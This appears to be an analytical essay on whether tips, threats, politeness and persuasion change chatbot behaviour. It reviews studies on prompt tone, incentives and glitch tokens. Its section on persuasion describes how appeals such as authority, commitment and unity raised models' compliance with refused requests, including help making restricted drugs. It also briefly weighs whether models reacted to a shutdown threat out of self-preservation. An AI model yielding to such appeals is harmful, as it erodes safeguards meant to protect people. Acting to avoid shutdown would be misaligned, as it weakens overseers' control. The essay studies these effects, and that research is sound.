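Users advise one another to offer a chatbot a tip, threaten it, say please, or tell it that it is an expert. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said that models "tend to do better if you threaten them". *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li et al., 2023), which introduced the EmotionPrompt method, reported that emotional appeals could improve performance. By the end of that year, a social media post had claimed the same for tips. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested promises of tips from $1 to $1,000 on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

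Each piece of advice is a forecast that a change in wording will improve the answers. How believable the forecast is depends on what one takes the system to be. If it is an agent that wants rewards, it should try harder when offered one. If it imitates human writing, it should continue the text as people would, so an insult should get a worse answer and an expert role a better one. If it responds only to the question, the added wording should make no difference.

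| Change to the prompt | Agent that wants the reward | Imitator of human writing | Indifferent answerer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip or threat, question beyond its knowledge | No change | Depends on what follows such text | No change |
| Tip or threat, task where effort shows | Better work | Depends on what follows such text | No change |
| Insult | No change | Worse answer | No change |
| "You are an expert" | No change | Better answer | No change |

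The imitator is the hardest to pin down, since people respond to tips and insults in every possible way somewhere in the training text.

### Tips and threats on science questions

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School ran a large test of this advice in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*. They compared a plain prompt with eight variants. Two promised a tip, of a thousand or a trillion dollars. Three threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. One said the answer was very important to the user's career, and one was an email warning the model would have to be shut down if it made any mistakes. The longest told the model it was an expert who desperately needed money for its mother's cancer treatment and could earn a billion dollars.

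The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They answered the 198 multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond, which cover biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the field score about 65 percent on these questions. The models also answered 100 engineering questions from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt.

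No tip or threat reliably raised average scores. Of the 80 comparisons with the plain prompt, 15 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about four at the usual threshold. So wording probably had some real effects, but it raised some scores and lowered others. Fourteen of the 15 significant differences involved the two Gemini models.

The biggest gain was nearly 10 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the engineering questions with the cancer story prompt. That prompt combined an expert role, a sad story, an enormous reward and an instruction to complete the task fully, so nobody can tell which part helped. The email about shutdown lowered the Gemini models' scores because they often responded to the email instead of answering the question. Those responses may well have been imitation, since a model that wanted to avoid being shut down would have had every reason to answer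 the question.

Accuracy on some individual questions changed far more than the averages did, rising by as much as 36 points or falling by as much as 35. Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt.

Some of these swings may be luck. If a model gets a question right half the time whatever the wording, two sets of 25 trials will still differ by 36 percentage points or more about once in 65 comparisons. The GPQA test alone involved 7,920 comparisons (198 questions, eight altered prompts and five models). Even if only a tenth of them involved such questions, chance would produce about a dozen swings that large.

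An earlier study by the same group, *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), has better evidence that wording can change the answer to a particular question. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered each GPQA question 100 times after "Please answer the following question" and 100 times after "I order you to answer the following question". On one question, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 percentage points between the two wordings, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. With 100 trials per wording, chance would hardly ever produce a gap of even 30 points.

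Averaged over all the questions, the differences were close to zero. The only significant one was in the share of questions GPT-4o-mini got right more than half the time, which was 6.6 points lower with "I order you". Leaving out an instruction on how to format the answer had a larger effect, reducing the share of questions answered correctly all 100 times by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o-mini.

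The swings may be large because the program always picked the most probable token in this test. If two answers are nearly tied, a slight change in their probabilities can then switch almost every reply from one to the other. Any rewording could do this, so a swing between "please" and "I order you" isn't necessarily a response to politeness. To show that it is, a researcher would have to try several polite and several rude wordings, and find that the polite ones produce results closer to each other's than to those of the rude ones.

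### Two questions out of fifty

In the best-known study of politeness in prompts, rude prompts produced more accurate answers than polite ones. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, history and science, each written in five tones. The very polite versions began with phrases such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the very rude ones with phrases such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Average accuracy over ten runs was 80.8 percent for very polite prompts and 84.8 percent for very rude ones.

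The gap of four percentage points is only two of the 50 questions, but Dobariya and Kumar got a p-value so small that it rounded to zero because they compared the scores of the ten runs. The very polite scores all lay between 80 and 82 percent and the very rude ones between 82 and 86, so the gap was large compared with the variation between runs. This is good evidence that the gap would have reappeared if they had immediately asked GPT-4o the same 50 questions again, but very weak evidence about any other questions.

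Measuring the same ten people a hundred times gives a very exact average height for those ten, but not for the country. If a researcher asks N questions and runs each one R times in both tones, the uncertainty in the measured effect has two parts:

variance = σ²(questions) / N + σ²(runs) / (N × R)

The first σ² is how much the true effect of tone varies from question to question, and the second is how much the result for one question varies from run to run. More runs reduce only the second part.

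Suppose the rude wording led GPT-4o to answer four more questions correctly but to miss two it otherwise got right. The net gain is two of the 50 questions, or four percentage points. If we treat the 50 questions as a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on new questions runs from about −6 to +14 points, so rudeness could either help or hurt accuracy. If the wording changed the result on the same share of questions in a larger test, the researcher would need roughly 300 questions for the interval around a four-point difference to exclude zero, and about 4,700 for a one-point difference.

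### The advantage of rudeness disappears

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this mistake by calculating its intervals over questions. It tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six subjects, using one very polite and one very rude opening from Dobariya and Kumar.

Very rude prompts did worse in 27 of 36 comparisons with polite or neutral ones and better in five. But only three of the 36 differences were statistically significant, all of them in philosophy or law, and the largest was 3.2 points. Chance alone would produce about two significant differences. The 36 comparisons also overlap, since the same rude answers are compared with both the polite and the neutral ones. The results lean toward rudeness slightly reducing performance, as the imitator model predicts, but a forecast of no change would have been nearly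 right.

Dobariya and Kumar then tested GPT-4o again. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a longer study also called *Mind Your Tone*, reran the 50 questions in February 2026 and added 570 from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. A few months later, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, used a set of 570 MMLU questions selected in the same way, but with new wordings and an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4o's accuracy in the four experiments was as follows:

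| Experiment | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Rude minus polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, 2025 | 80.8% | 82.2% | 84.8% | +4.0 |
| 50 questions, February 2026 | 82.2% | 80.4% | 82.6% | +0.4 |
| 570 questions | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | +0.2 |
| 570 questions, new wordings, written reasoning | 88.5% | 87.8% | 88.2% | −0.3 |

Even on the original questions, the advantage of rudeness shrank from two questions to a fifth of a question. A forecaster who relied on the small p-value from 2025 would have been badly overconfident.

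Other models seemed to react strongly to more extreme prompts. In the first test on 570 questions, GPT-5-nano's accuracy was 82.4 percent with a neutral prompt but 71.2 percent when the user threatened to destroy it. Flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy from 70.9 to 60.5 percent. Drops of more than ten points on that many questions are unlikely to be due to chance.

The drops nearly disappeared when the prompts were reworded and the models wrote out their reasoning. GPT-5-nano scored 86.4 percent with the neutral prompt and 86.9 percent with a threat, and flattery lowered Flash Lite's score by only 1.4 points. The experiment made both changes at once, so we can't tell which one made the difference. But anyone who had concluded that GPT-5-nano fears threats would have predicted this second result poorly.

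In the later experiment, answer length differed more clearly between tones than accuracy did, but the prompts also gave different instructions. Flash Lite wrote an average of 1,222 tokens after the neutral prompt, which asked for "the single letter corresponding to the correct option", and 2,195 after the polite one, which asked the model to evaluate the question carefully. The rude prompt, which produced GPT-4o's shortest answers, told the model not to give any extra text. A model that ignored tone but followed instructions could have produced many of these differences.

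Results for one language may not carry over to another. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in English, Hindi and Spanish with friendly, deferential, blunt, condescending and plainly direct prompts. Llama 3 did best with blunt challenges in English and deferential requests in Hindi, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with friendly requests in English. In Spanish, all five models scored highest with blunt challenges.

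The study's score averages eight automatic measures, including readability, conciseness and how similar each sentence is to the next. None measures factual accuracy, so a fluent wrong answer can score well. According to the study's summary, polite prompts improve average quality by up to 11 percent, but this gain seems to come from conversations with a polite history, not from polite requests. In English, plain commands average 0.628 across the five models, while friendly requests average 0.595, the lowest of the five tones.

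### Tips on tasks where effort matters

The Wharton results don't show that the intentional stance fails for language models. Someone who modeled GPT-4o as greedy should also have predicted that offering it a trillion dollars would change its GPQA score little, because money doesn't give a person knowledge of physics in the middle of an exam. If she gave "no average gain" a probability of 0.9 and someone who modeled it as indifferent to money gave 0.95, the result changes the odds between the two models by a factor of less than 1.06.

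The forecast also depends on the agent's beliefs. A well-read assistant would know that a user who promises a trillion dollars won't pay. A fair test needs a task where extra effort improves the result, and a reward that the agent could plausibly want and expect to receive.

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether promising payment improves the accuracy of 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models did eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as counting the zeros in a table, solving small sudokus and copying distorted text. Average accuracy was 68.1 percent when the prompt said there was no payment and 68.6 percent when it promised $0.50 for each correct answer. Telling the models that they were human participants made no difference either.

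Belotti and colleagues say this is because models have no effort to adjust, since each query sets off a fixed computation. That is roughly true of a single token, but a model can write more tokens before it answers. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that threatening models with a loss of money consistently made their output longer, with mixed effects on performance. Belotti and colleagues' tasks left little room for this kind of effort. They limited each response to 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, and counted anything longer as wrong. All the models could also do the addition task perfectly without any incentive.

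Writing tasks leave more room for improvement. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translate Chinese into English. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to rank outcomes by each model's preferences, and the rankings predicted about 94 percent of held-out choices.

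They then told the model that its text was a competition entry, and that the sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. The two versions of the prompt differed only in whether the model had ranked that outcome high or low. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the prompts.

This design distinguishes an agent that wants the outcome from an imitator much better than an ordinary tip does. Both prompts contain a promise in the same tone, so an imitator has little reason to treat them differently, but an agent has a reason to work harder for the outcome it prefers. The essays written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in preference didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing.

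The models could write better when the prompt asked them to. With an added passage about the importance of the competition and the need to perform well, they produced the winning text 76.8 percent of the time. The improvement was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. So more effort could improve the texts, and the judges could detect the improvement, though the passage also made the texts longer and the judges tended to favor longer texts.

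These two results count against different models of the system. A forecast that preferred outcomes would win 75 percent of the time would have an average log loss of 0.82 per pair, worse than the 0.69 for a 50–50 guess. But on the added passage, a 75 percent forecast would have a log loss of only 0.54, better than the 0.69 for the 50–50 guess implied by the indifferent answerer model.

Zhou and Ackerman also varied the role they gave the chatbot. Texts it wrote as a "world-class" writer or translator beat those it wrote as a "skilled" one 61.2 percent of the time. The effect was largest for essays, at 74.4 percent, and too small to distinguish from chance for translations. This fits the imitator model, but the judges compared writing quality, so it doesn't show that telling a chatbot it is an expert makes its facts more reliable.

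When winning would instead fund something harmful, the texts won only 40.5 percent of the time against texts from a prompt with no sponsor, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals. So what the prize would fund affected what the models wrote.

An intentional forecast can fit all of these results if it attributes different desires to the assistant character. If the character wants to do what the user asks and to avoid helping with harm, it has no reason to save its best work for the outcomes it prefers. It should write better when the user asks for better writing, and worse for a harmful cause. But this attribution came after the results, so it needs to be tested on new cases. For example, a calm request for the best possible essay should work about as well as a dramatic speech about the competition. If the speech works much better, the model is more likely to be imitating high-stakes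 writing.

Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models of 2026, and a model might still act on its preferences in some other setting. But *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports a similar result. Merely stating an incentive in the prompt had no effect on behavior in any of the four tasks that included one. The paper distinguishes stated incentives from those that change the actual payoffs, which may still matter.

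*Trust Over Fear* (2026) compared instructions for coding agents that worked on their own for many steps to find faults in software. Instructions based on fear, which are popular among programmers, gave no significant improvement over plain ones. Instructions based on trust led the agents to find 25 percent more hidden problems (p = 0.016).

That is a larger effect than most of the politeness studies found, on work where looking further can help. But the 135 results came from five runs under three conditions, or nine results per condition in each run. If these were the same nine tasks each time, more runs would provide little evidence about a tenth task. A programmer who wants to know whether trust will help on her own code should test both kinds of instructions on many different faults, with the same advice about how to search in both.

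## When ordinary language overcomes a refusal

Offering a chatbot a tip or threatening it rarely makes it more accurate, but ordinary social appeals can change whether it answers at all. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its post-training trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are meaningless to a reader, but others are plain sentences like those people use to persuade each other, and one possible explanation for why these work is that the chatbot was persuaded.

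### Seven principles of influence

The psychologist Robert Cialdini groups persuasive appeals under seven principles. People are more likely to agree to a request if an expert supports it (authority), if it fits with something they have already agreed to (commitment), if they like the person asking (liking), or if they owe that person a favor (reciprocity). They are also more likely to agree if time or supply is short (scarcity), if many others have agreed (social proof), or if they share an identity with the person asking (unity).

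*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), which Cialdini co-wrote, tested all seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini. The researchers used two requests that the model is supposed to refuse, one for an insult and one for help making a restricted drug. For each principle and request, they wrote a message that used the principle and a control of similar length, tone and context that didn't. They ran each message 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations, and had a language model judge the replies. GPT-4o mini complied with 33.3 percent of the controls and 72.0 percent of the persuasive messages.

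Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, ran a larger test on three models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All the requests were for help making one of six regulated substances. The test included 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and message type, or 126,000 in total. Compliance rose from 35.3 to 51.3 percent. Dolan (2026) reports in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that these figures include partial help.

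The table gives the percentage of replies that complied, first with the control and then with the persuasive message:

| Principle | Insult, GPT-4o mini | Drug, GPT-4o mini | Drugs, three 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9 → 72.4 | 4.7 → 95.2 | 25 → 35 |
| Commitment | 18.8 → 100 | 0.7 → 100 | 47 → 83 |
| Liking | 28.3 → 49.6 | 99.9 → 99.6 | 19 → 26 |
| Reciprocity | 12.2 → 22.5 | 85.4 → 92.3 | 24 → 31 |
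| Scarcity | 13.2 → 85.1 | 47.9 → 77.0 | 54 → 63 |
| Social proof | 90.4 → 95.8 | 1.0 → 17.5 | 57 → 76 |
| Unity | 2.1 → 46.5 | 29.6 → 54.2 | 23 → 45 |

The 2026 rates pool the three models. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Some individual increases were much larger than the averages. Knowledge at Wharton reports that, for one substance, the unity message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6 to 66 percent.

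These averages depend on which requests the researchers chose. For the 2026 study, they ran a pilot and picked substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. The gain of 16 points therefore applies to borderline requests, and a request that the models always refuse might show no gain. In a 2025 pilot with the larger GPT-4o, 10 of the 49 combinations of request and principle showed no gain because the model never complied with either the control or the persuasive message. In another 12, it always complied with the control. In the other 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23 to 33 percent. Averaged over all 49, the gain was at most about 6 points.

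The number of different messages also matters more than the number of conversations, because repeating a message does not test a new one. The 2026 study had one pair of messages for each of seven principles, with different substances filled in. If persuasion made no difference, all seven pairs would favor the persuasive message only once in 128 tries, so the direction of the effect is probably real. But Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance fell sharply when newer models detected a tactic, and that the researchers had to make some appeals subtler. If they revised messages that failed, their results are better evidence that persuasion can work than of how often a typical attempt would succeed.

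### Three explanations

The first explanation, which takes the intentional stance, is that the assistant wants to help and to avoid harm, and that the message persuaded it the request was harmless or gave it a reason to agree.

The message may instead have changed which character was replying. When a respected expert asks for something, the conversation resembles many in the training text where the other person says yes, so the network would produce a character who says yes.

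The third explanation uses the design stance. Refusal training covered some kinds of wording better than others, and the message used wording that it covered poorly. If so, an equally unusual message with no persuasive content would have worked as well.

| | Persuasive message against its control | Ranking of the principles | Rewording that wouldn't matter to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded agent | Persuasive message does better | Close to the human ranking | Little effect |
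| More compliant character | Persuasive message usually does better | Follows how often each appeal precedes agreement in text | Matters if it suggests a different speaker or kind of text |
| Gap in refusal training | Either may do better | Unrelated to the human ranking | Can have a large effect |

### One request, from 0.7 to 99.9 percent

The persuasive message did better than its control in 13 of the 14 pairs in 2025 and in all seven in 2026. If the messages worked only because they fell into gaps, the controls should have done better about half the time. The results are therefore good evidence that the persuasive content mattered.

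GPT-4o mini's compliance varied widely among the controls, though. All seven controls for the 2025 drug request asked for the same thing without using a principle of influence, but the model complied with one 0.7 percent of the time and with another 99.9 percent. The difference between those two would not lead a cautious chemist to refuse one and help with the other. Gaps in refusal training explain this variation much better than persuasion does.

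The result of one control for the insult request is also hard to explain as persuasion. The control message included a claim that most other models had refused, which should discourage anyone who follows the crowd. GPT-4o mini still complied 90.4 percent of the time, compared with 18.8 percent for the request alone. But the message also contained reassurances that might sway a person, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the claim about other models.

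A forecaster can measure how much the persuasive content of a message helps her predict the reply. If she knows only that GPT-4o mini complied with the 2025 drug request 57.5 percent of the time overall, her expected log loss is 0.68 nats per reply. The loss falls to 0.61 if she also knows whether each message used a principle of influence, and the average compliance rates for messages with and without one. It falls to 0.30 if she instead knows the measured rate for each exact message. With the pooled 2026 rates, the three figures are 0.68, 0.67 and 0.60. Persuasion is a real pattern in these replies, but a small one compared with the effect of the particular wording.

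The commitment messages had the largest effect in every column of the table, but they were the least well matched to their controls. They included an earlier exchange that the controls lacked, so the longer conversation or the model's own previous reply might have caused the effect. Excluding these messages lowers the average gain from 39 points to about 30 in 2025, and from 16 to about 12 in 2026.

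The character explanation fits both the steady advantage of persuasive messages and the large differences between controls, but only because it is so flexible. Someone could say of any control with a high rate that it called up a compliant character, and nobody predicted which ones would. To test the explanation, a researcher could write ten versions of each message that people judge to be equivalent, then ask other people to predict from each version what sort of character would reply. If those predictions are no more accurate than guessing the average rate, the test doesn't support the explanation.

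### No human ranking to compare

The ranking of the principles is weaker evidence than it looks. The Wharton studies didn't test the same messages on people, so there is no human ranking to compare with. A principle whose control already gets 99.9 percent compliance also has almost no room to improve. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles because the size of each principle's effect varied so much with its wording.

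Commitment had the largest effect in both studies, but the ranking of the other techniques changed. Authority raised compliance with the drug request by 91 points in 2025 and by 10 in 2026, when both the models and the messages were different. The ranking also changed within the 2025 study when the team asked the same model for other insults and drugs.

The size of the effects doesn't match what happens with people either. Meincke and colleagues estimate that their 2025 effects were about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments. The 2026 effects were smaller, which they attribute partly to the models' reasoning and partly to an easier request in the earlier study. Better refusal training could also explain the decline. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes a similar mismatch in an experiment that gave fourteen models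 a text version of a game people had played.

### Principals and teachers

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) provides more direct evidence about characters, because it assigned them. It gave six models pairs of unequal roles, such as principal and teacher, and had one speaker make an unsafe request of the other. All six models complied more often when the higher-ranking speaker made the request, by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. GPT-5 complied with 7.4 percent of requests from a superior and 5.2 percent from a subordinate.

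The same network refuses slightly more or less often depending on the role it is playing. The models resemble people only in some ways. In human groups, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than others do, and four of the six models reproduced this pattern. Lower-ranking people also tend to adapt their style to the other speaker's more than higher-ranking people do, but Vijjini and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind in any of the models.

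### Harmful but not refused

If a message persuaded the assistant that a request was harmless, the network's activations might show the change. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, recorded activations in three small open models at the end of the user's request and at the end of the whole input, just before the reply. The activations grouped requests mainly by whether they were harmful at the first point and mainly by whether the model would refuse at the second. Most harmful requests that the model answered still fell in the harmful group at the first point.

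To check that these patterns affected behavior, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests, added a question about whether the request could cause harm, and shifted the models' activations. A shift toward "harmful" made the models answer yes, but after a shift toward "refusal" they still answered no. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation between harmfulness and refusal in five model families.

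Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. A gap in refusal training would produce this pattern, but a character who doesn't mind causing harm might too. When requests were reworded persuasively, the models sometimes represented them as harmless. That is closer to persuasion, but the new wording may just have contained fewer signs of harm.

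These results can't settle what happened in the Wharton studies, which used commercial models whose activations outsiders can't record. But an outsider could ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether the request it had answered was harmful. If the answer is yes even when the model is shown the persuasive message, that would be evidence against the persuasion explanation.

### "Parahuman"

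Meincke and colleagues call the models "parahuman", which they define as "acting in ways that closely mimic human motivation and behavior". They mean that a model may behave as if it felt embarrassed or wanted to fit in, and they don't claim that it has such feelings. The word fits the direction of the effects, since appeals that persuade people usually worked on the models too, but not so much the size of the effects or their sensitivity to trivial wording. Readers will make bad forecasts if they take "parahuman" to mean that a chatbot will respond to each message as a person would.

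An obvious objection is that the models only reproduce patterns in human text, and Meincke and colleagues consider this the most plausible account. People in the training text often defer to experts and return favors, and human raters then reward polite, cooperative replies. According to Rambler's *Учёные выяснили, что ИИ научились перенимать социальные привычки*, a Russian news report on the study of rank, more safety tuning hardly changed the effects of status, which also suggests that the models learned these effects from human text.

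The objection counts against the idea that chatbots have human motives, but not against predicting them from beliefs and goals. Natural selection explains why a bird's behavior makes sense in terms of what it wants, and this doesn't make the bird less predictable. Training on human text can similarly explain why a chatbot's behavior makes sense in terms of beliefs and goals. It gives the forecaster a reason to expect that a few human-looking replies will be followed by more, which is what Millikan said a forecaster needs.

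But the intentional stance predicts what a rational agent would do, and a deadline doesn't make a dangerous recipe safer. Someone who expects a deadline to work is relying on what she knows about human weakness, which isn't part of Dennett's method. She could equally make this forecast from the design stance, since a network trained to continue human text should reproduce human weaknesses as well as good sense. The Wharton results therefore support predicting chatbots by analogy with people more than treating them as rational.

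The analogy should fail where a chatbot's situation differs from a person's. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that models were more likely to do something if told that a survey of people recommended it, but that a survey of AIs had no effect. We might expect an agent that thought of itself as an AI to care at least as much about what other AIs recommend, whereas a character drawn from human text would look to other people. In the 2025 insult test, however, the appeal to social proof was about other language models, and compliance still rose from 90.4 to 95.8 percent.

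## Inputs that change behavior but make no sense to a reader

Some inputs change what a network does for no reason a reader can see, such as an obscure username or a faint pattern laid over a photograph. An appeal to authority or a false deadline, by contrast, seems like it could sway a person. Researchers understand one kind of unexplained input, glitch tokens, fairly well. These are tokens in a model's vocabulary that rarely appeared in its training data and that produce erratic output.

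### A word that ChatGPT couldn't repeat

*SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports that ChatGPT answered "distribute" when asked to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", and "182" when asked to repeat "TheNitromeFan". An older GPT-3 model responded to similar requests with evasions such as "I can't hear you", with insults, and once with "You are a banana."

To find more of these strings, Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. They then gave ChatGPT the few thousand that GPT-3 seemed to get wrong, and ChatGPT failed on 374. Most of these failures were unremarkable, such as completing the word fragment "bsite" as "website", but Rumbelow and Watkins called 133 of the tokens "truly weird".

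### Why the network never learned the word

Developers build a model's vocabulary before training, usually with byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single characters or bytes as tokens, finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. A string that is common in the sample therefore gets its own token, whatever it means.

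Readers of the 2023 post traced several of the strangest tokens to a Reddit forum where people count upward together, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments, so their usernames were common enough to become tokens. The developers then trained the network on more carefully selected text, which probably left out most of those comments.

Byte-pair encoding also keeps the intermediate tokens it creates while building longer ones. For example, "TheNitrome" became a token as a step toward "TheNitromeFan". Since "Fan" nearly always follows it, the network would rarely receive the shorter token as input, even in text full of that username.

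A network represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the other weights. In many models, a token's input embedding improves only when the token appears in the training text. If the token never appears, its embedding keeps its random starting values, or shrinks toward zero if the developers use weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks the weights. The network also learns that the token is never the correct next one, so it gives the token almost no probability.

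When a user asks the network to repeat the token, the network therefore receives numbers that its other mechanisms never learned to handle, and the correct answer is a token it has learned never to produce.

### How many there are

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this explanation into a way of finding glitch tokens. In most models, they looked for unusually small input embeddings. Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, and for those they measured how closely each token resembled tokens that were known to be unused:

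distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

where e is the token's embedding and u is the average embedding of the unused tokens. A distance near 0 means that the two point in almost the same direction, so the token is probably untrained as well. Land and Bartolo then tried to get each model to repeat the most suspicious 2 percent of its tokens. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of even 1 percent.

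Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1 and 1 percent of the vocabulary, but the number depended heavily on where the vocabulary came from:

| Model | Source of its vocabulary | Tokens in vocabulary | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 50,277 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Taken from GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 178 |
| GPT-2 XL | Built for GPT-2 | 50,257 | 67 |
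| GPT-J 6B | Taken from GPT-2 | 50,400 | 200 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Extended from an OpenAI vocabulary | 151,646 | 2,450 |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo have nearly the same vocabulary but different training text, and OLMo has almost eighteen times as many confirmed tokens. The Qwen figure is probably too low, because Land and Bartolo tested only 2,966 of the model's tokens and confirmed most of them.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) reported much higher figures after testing every token in ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. It classified between 11.9 and 19.5 percent of tokens as glitch tokens. Its definition was much broader, so these figures don't show that the problem has grown. A token counted if the model failed to repeat it exactly, spell it or count its characters, and language models can struggle to spell and count even with well-trained tokens. On the repetition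 test alone, between about 7 and 10 percent of tokens failed. That is still far more than Land and Bartolo found, but a single wrong character was enough to fail.

The simple explanation also doesn't cover every newer case. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The network had evidently learned something about the word's meaning. Finke also examined gpt-oss, an open model with the same vocabulary. About 936 tokens had very small embeddings, but many of the oddest tokens, including phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites, had unusually large embeddings, so a search for only small embeddings would have missed them.

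### Who could have predicted it

A forecaster who treats ChatGPT as a helpful agent would expect it to repeat any word a user types, because the task is easy and a helpful agent would want to do what the user asks. If she gave a correct repetition a probability of 0.99, she would lose 4.6 nats on each glitch token it failed to repeat. ChatGPT's beliefs and goals would give her no reason to make an exception for "SolidGoldMagikarp" but not for an equally silly username that the vocabulary splits into familiar pieces.

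Someone who knows how developers built the model can do much better at finding under-trained tokens. When Land and Bartolo tested nearly the whole vocabulary of OLMo, they confirmed that 191 of 49,575 tokens, or 0.4 percent, were under-trained. The rate was about 18 percent among the 2 percent of tokens whose embeddings looked most suspicious, and about 0.03 percent among the rest.

This knowledge also helps with models whose weights are secret. Land and Bartolo took suspicious tokens from open models that shared a vocabulary with GPT-4, and found that OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. They also searched Claude 2's published vocabulary for long tokens, such as "TheNitrome", that are contained in even longer ones. Some of these caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none seemed to affect the Claude 3 models, which apparently use a different vocabulary.

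In the most direct experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with a sequence of ordinary tokens that spells the same string, so the text looked the same to a reader. On average, 85 percent of the glitch tokens then passed all three tests. The choice of sequence mattered, since undoing the last merge fixed only about 40 percent in the three models where they tried it.

Knowing how a model was built helps us predict that it will fail much better than it helps us predict what the model will say instead. One reader of the 2023 post suggested that ChatGPT turned usernames into numbers because the counting forum surrounded those names with numbers. That would explain the output "182", which nobody had predicted.

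Once the forecaster knows about the faulty embedding, attributing beliefs to the model may help predict some of the evasions. Another reader asked ChatGPT what a glitch token meant, then told it to repeat the question. It answered "What is?", as if the token had been missing. Someone who believed the speaker had left out a word might well say "I can't hear you", but would be less likely to say "You are a banana."

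Ordinary phrases can also produce strange replies, without a glitch token. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, Hruss (2026) describes giving Claude Opus 5 the phrase "see the below" followed by a dash. Claude responded with strange text and, when asked, attributed that text to the user. Hruss thinks it was completing an unfinished message, as a network fresh from pretraining would. If so, asking it to see "the math proof below" should produce a proof, and Hruss reports that it does. Tang and colleagues cite Hruss as evidence that glitch tokens persist in Claude Opus 5, but an under-trained token would give no reason to expect the proof.

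### Strings that change a refusal

Strings of apparent nonsense, found automatically, can also change whether a model refuses a request. They contain no argument and, to a human reader, don't suggest a different speaker, so the most natural explanation is a gap in refusal training. If so, the assistant's refusals depend partly on input patterns unrelated to whether helping would cause harm.

How much these inputs matter to a forecaster depends on who chooses them. Suppose a chatbot refuses every dangerous request except those containing a nonsense string that makes it comply, and the forecaster always gives refusal a probability of 0.98. If one request in 10,000 contains such a string, these failures add only about 0.0004 nats to her average log loss. If someone who wants the chatbot to comply chooses every request, the forecaster's loss could be 3.9 nats each time.

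A string that looks like nonsense to people may still contain something the network learned to use. Researchers have studied this possibility most closely in image classifiers.

### Patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and a network labeled it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

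Tiny changes to an input can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a network multiplies each of 100,000 pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, by either +1 or −1 and adds up the results. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that increases the total would raise it by 1,000, although no pixel would look different. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes can accumulate through their layers in a similar way.

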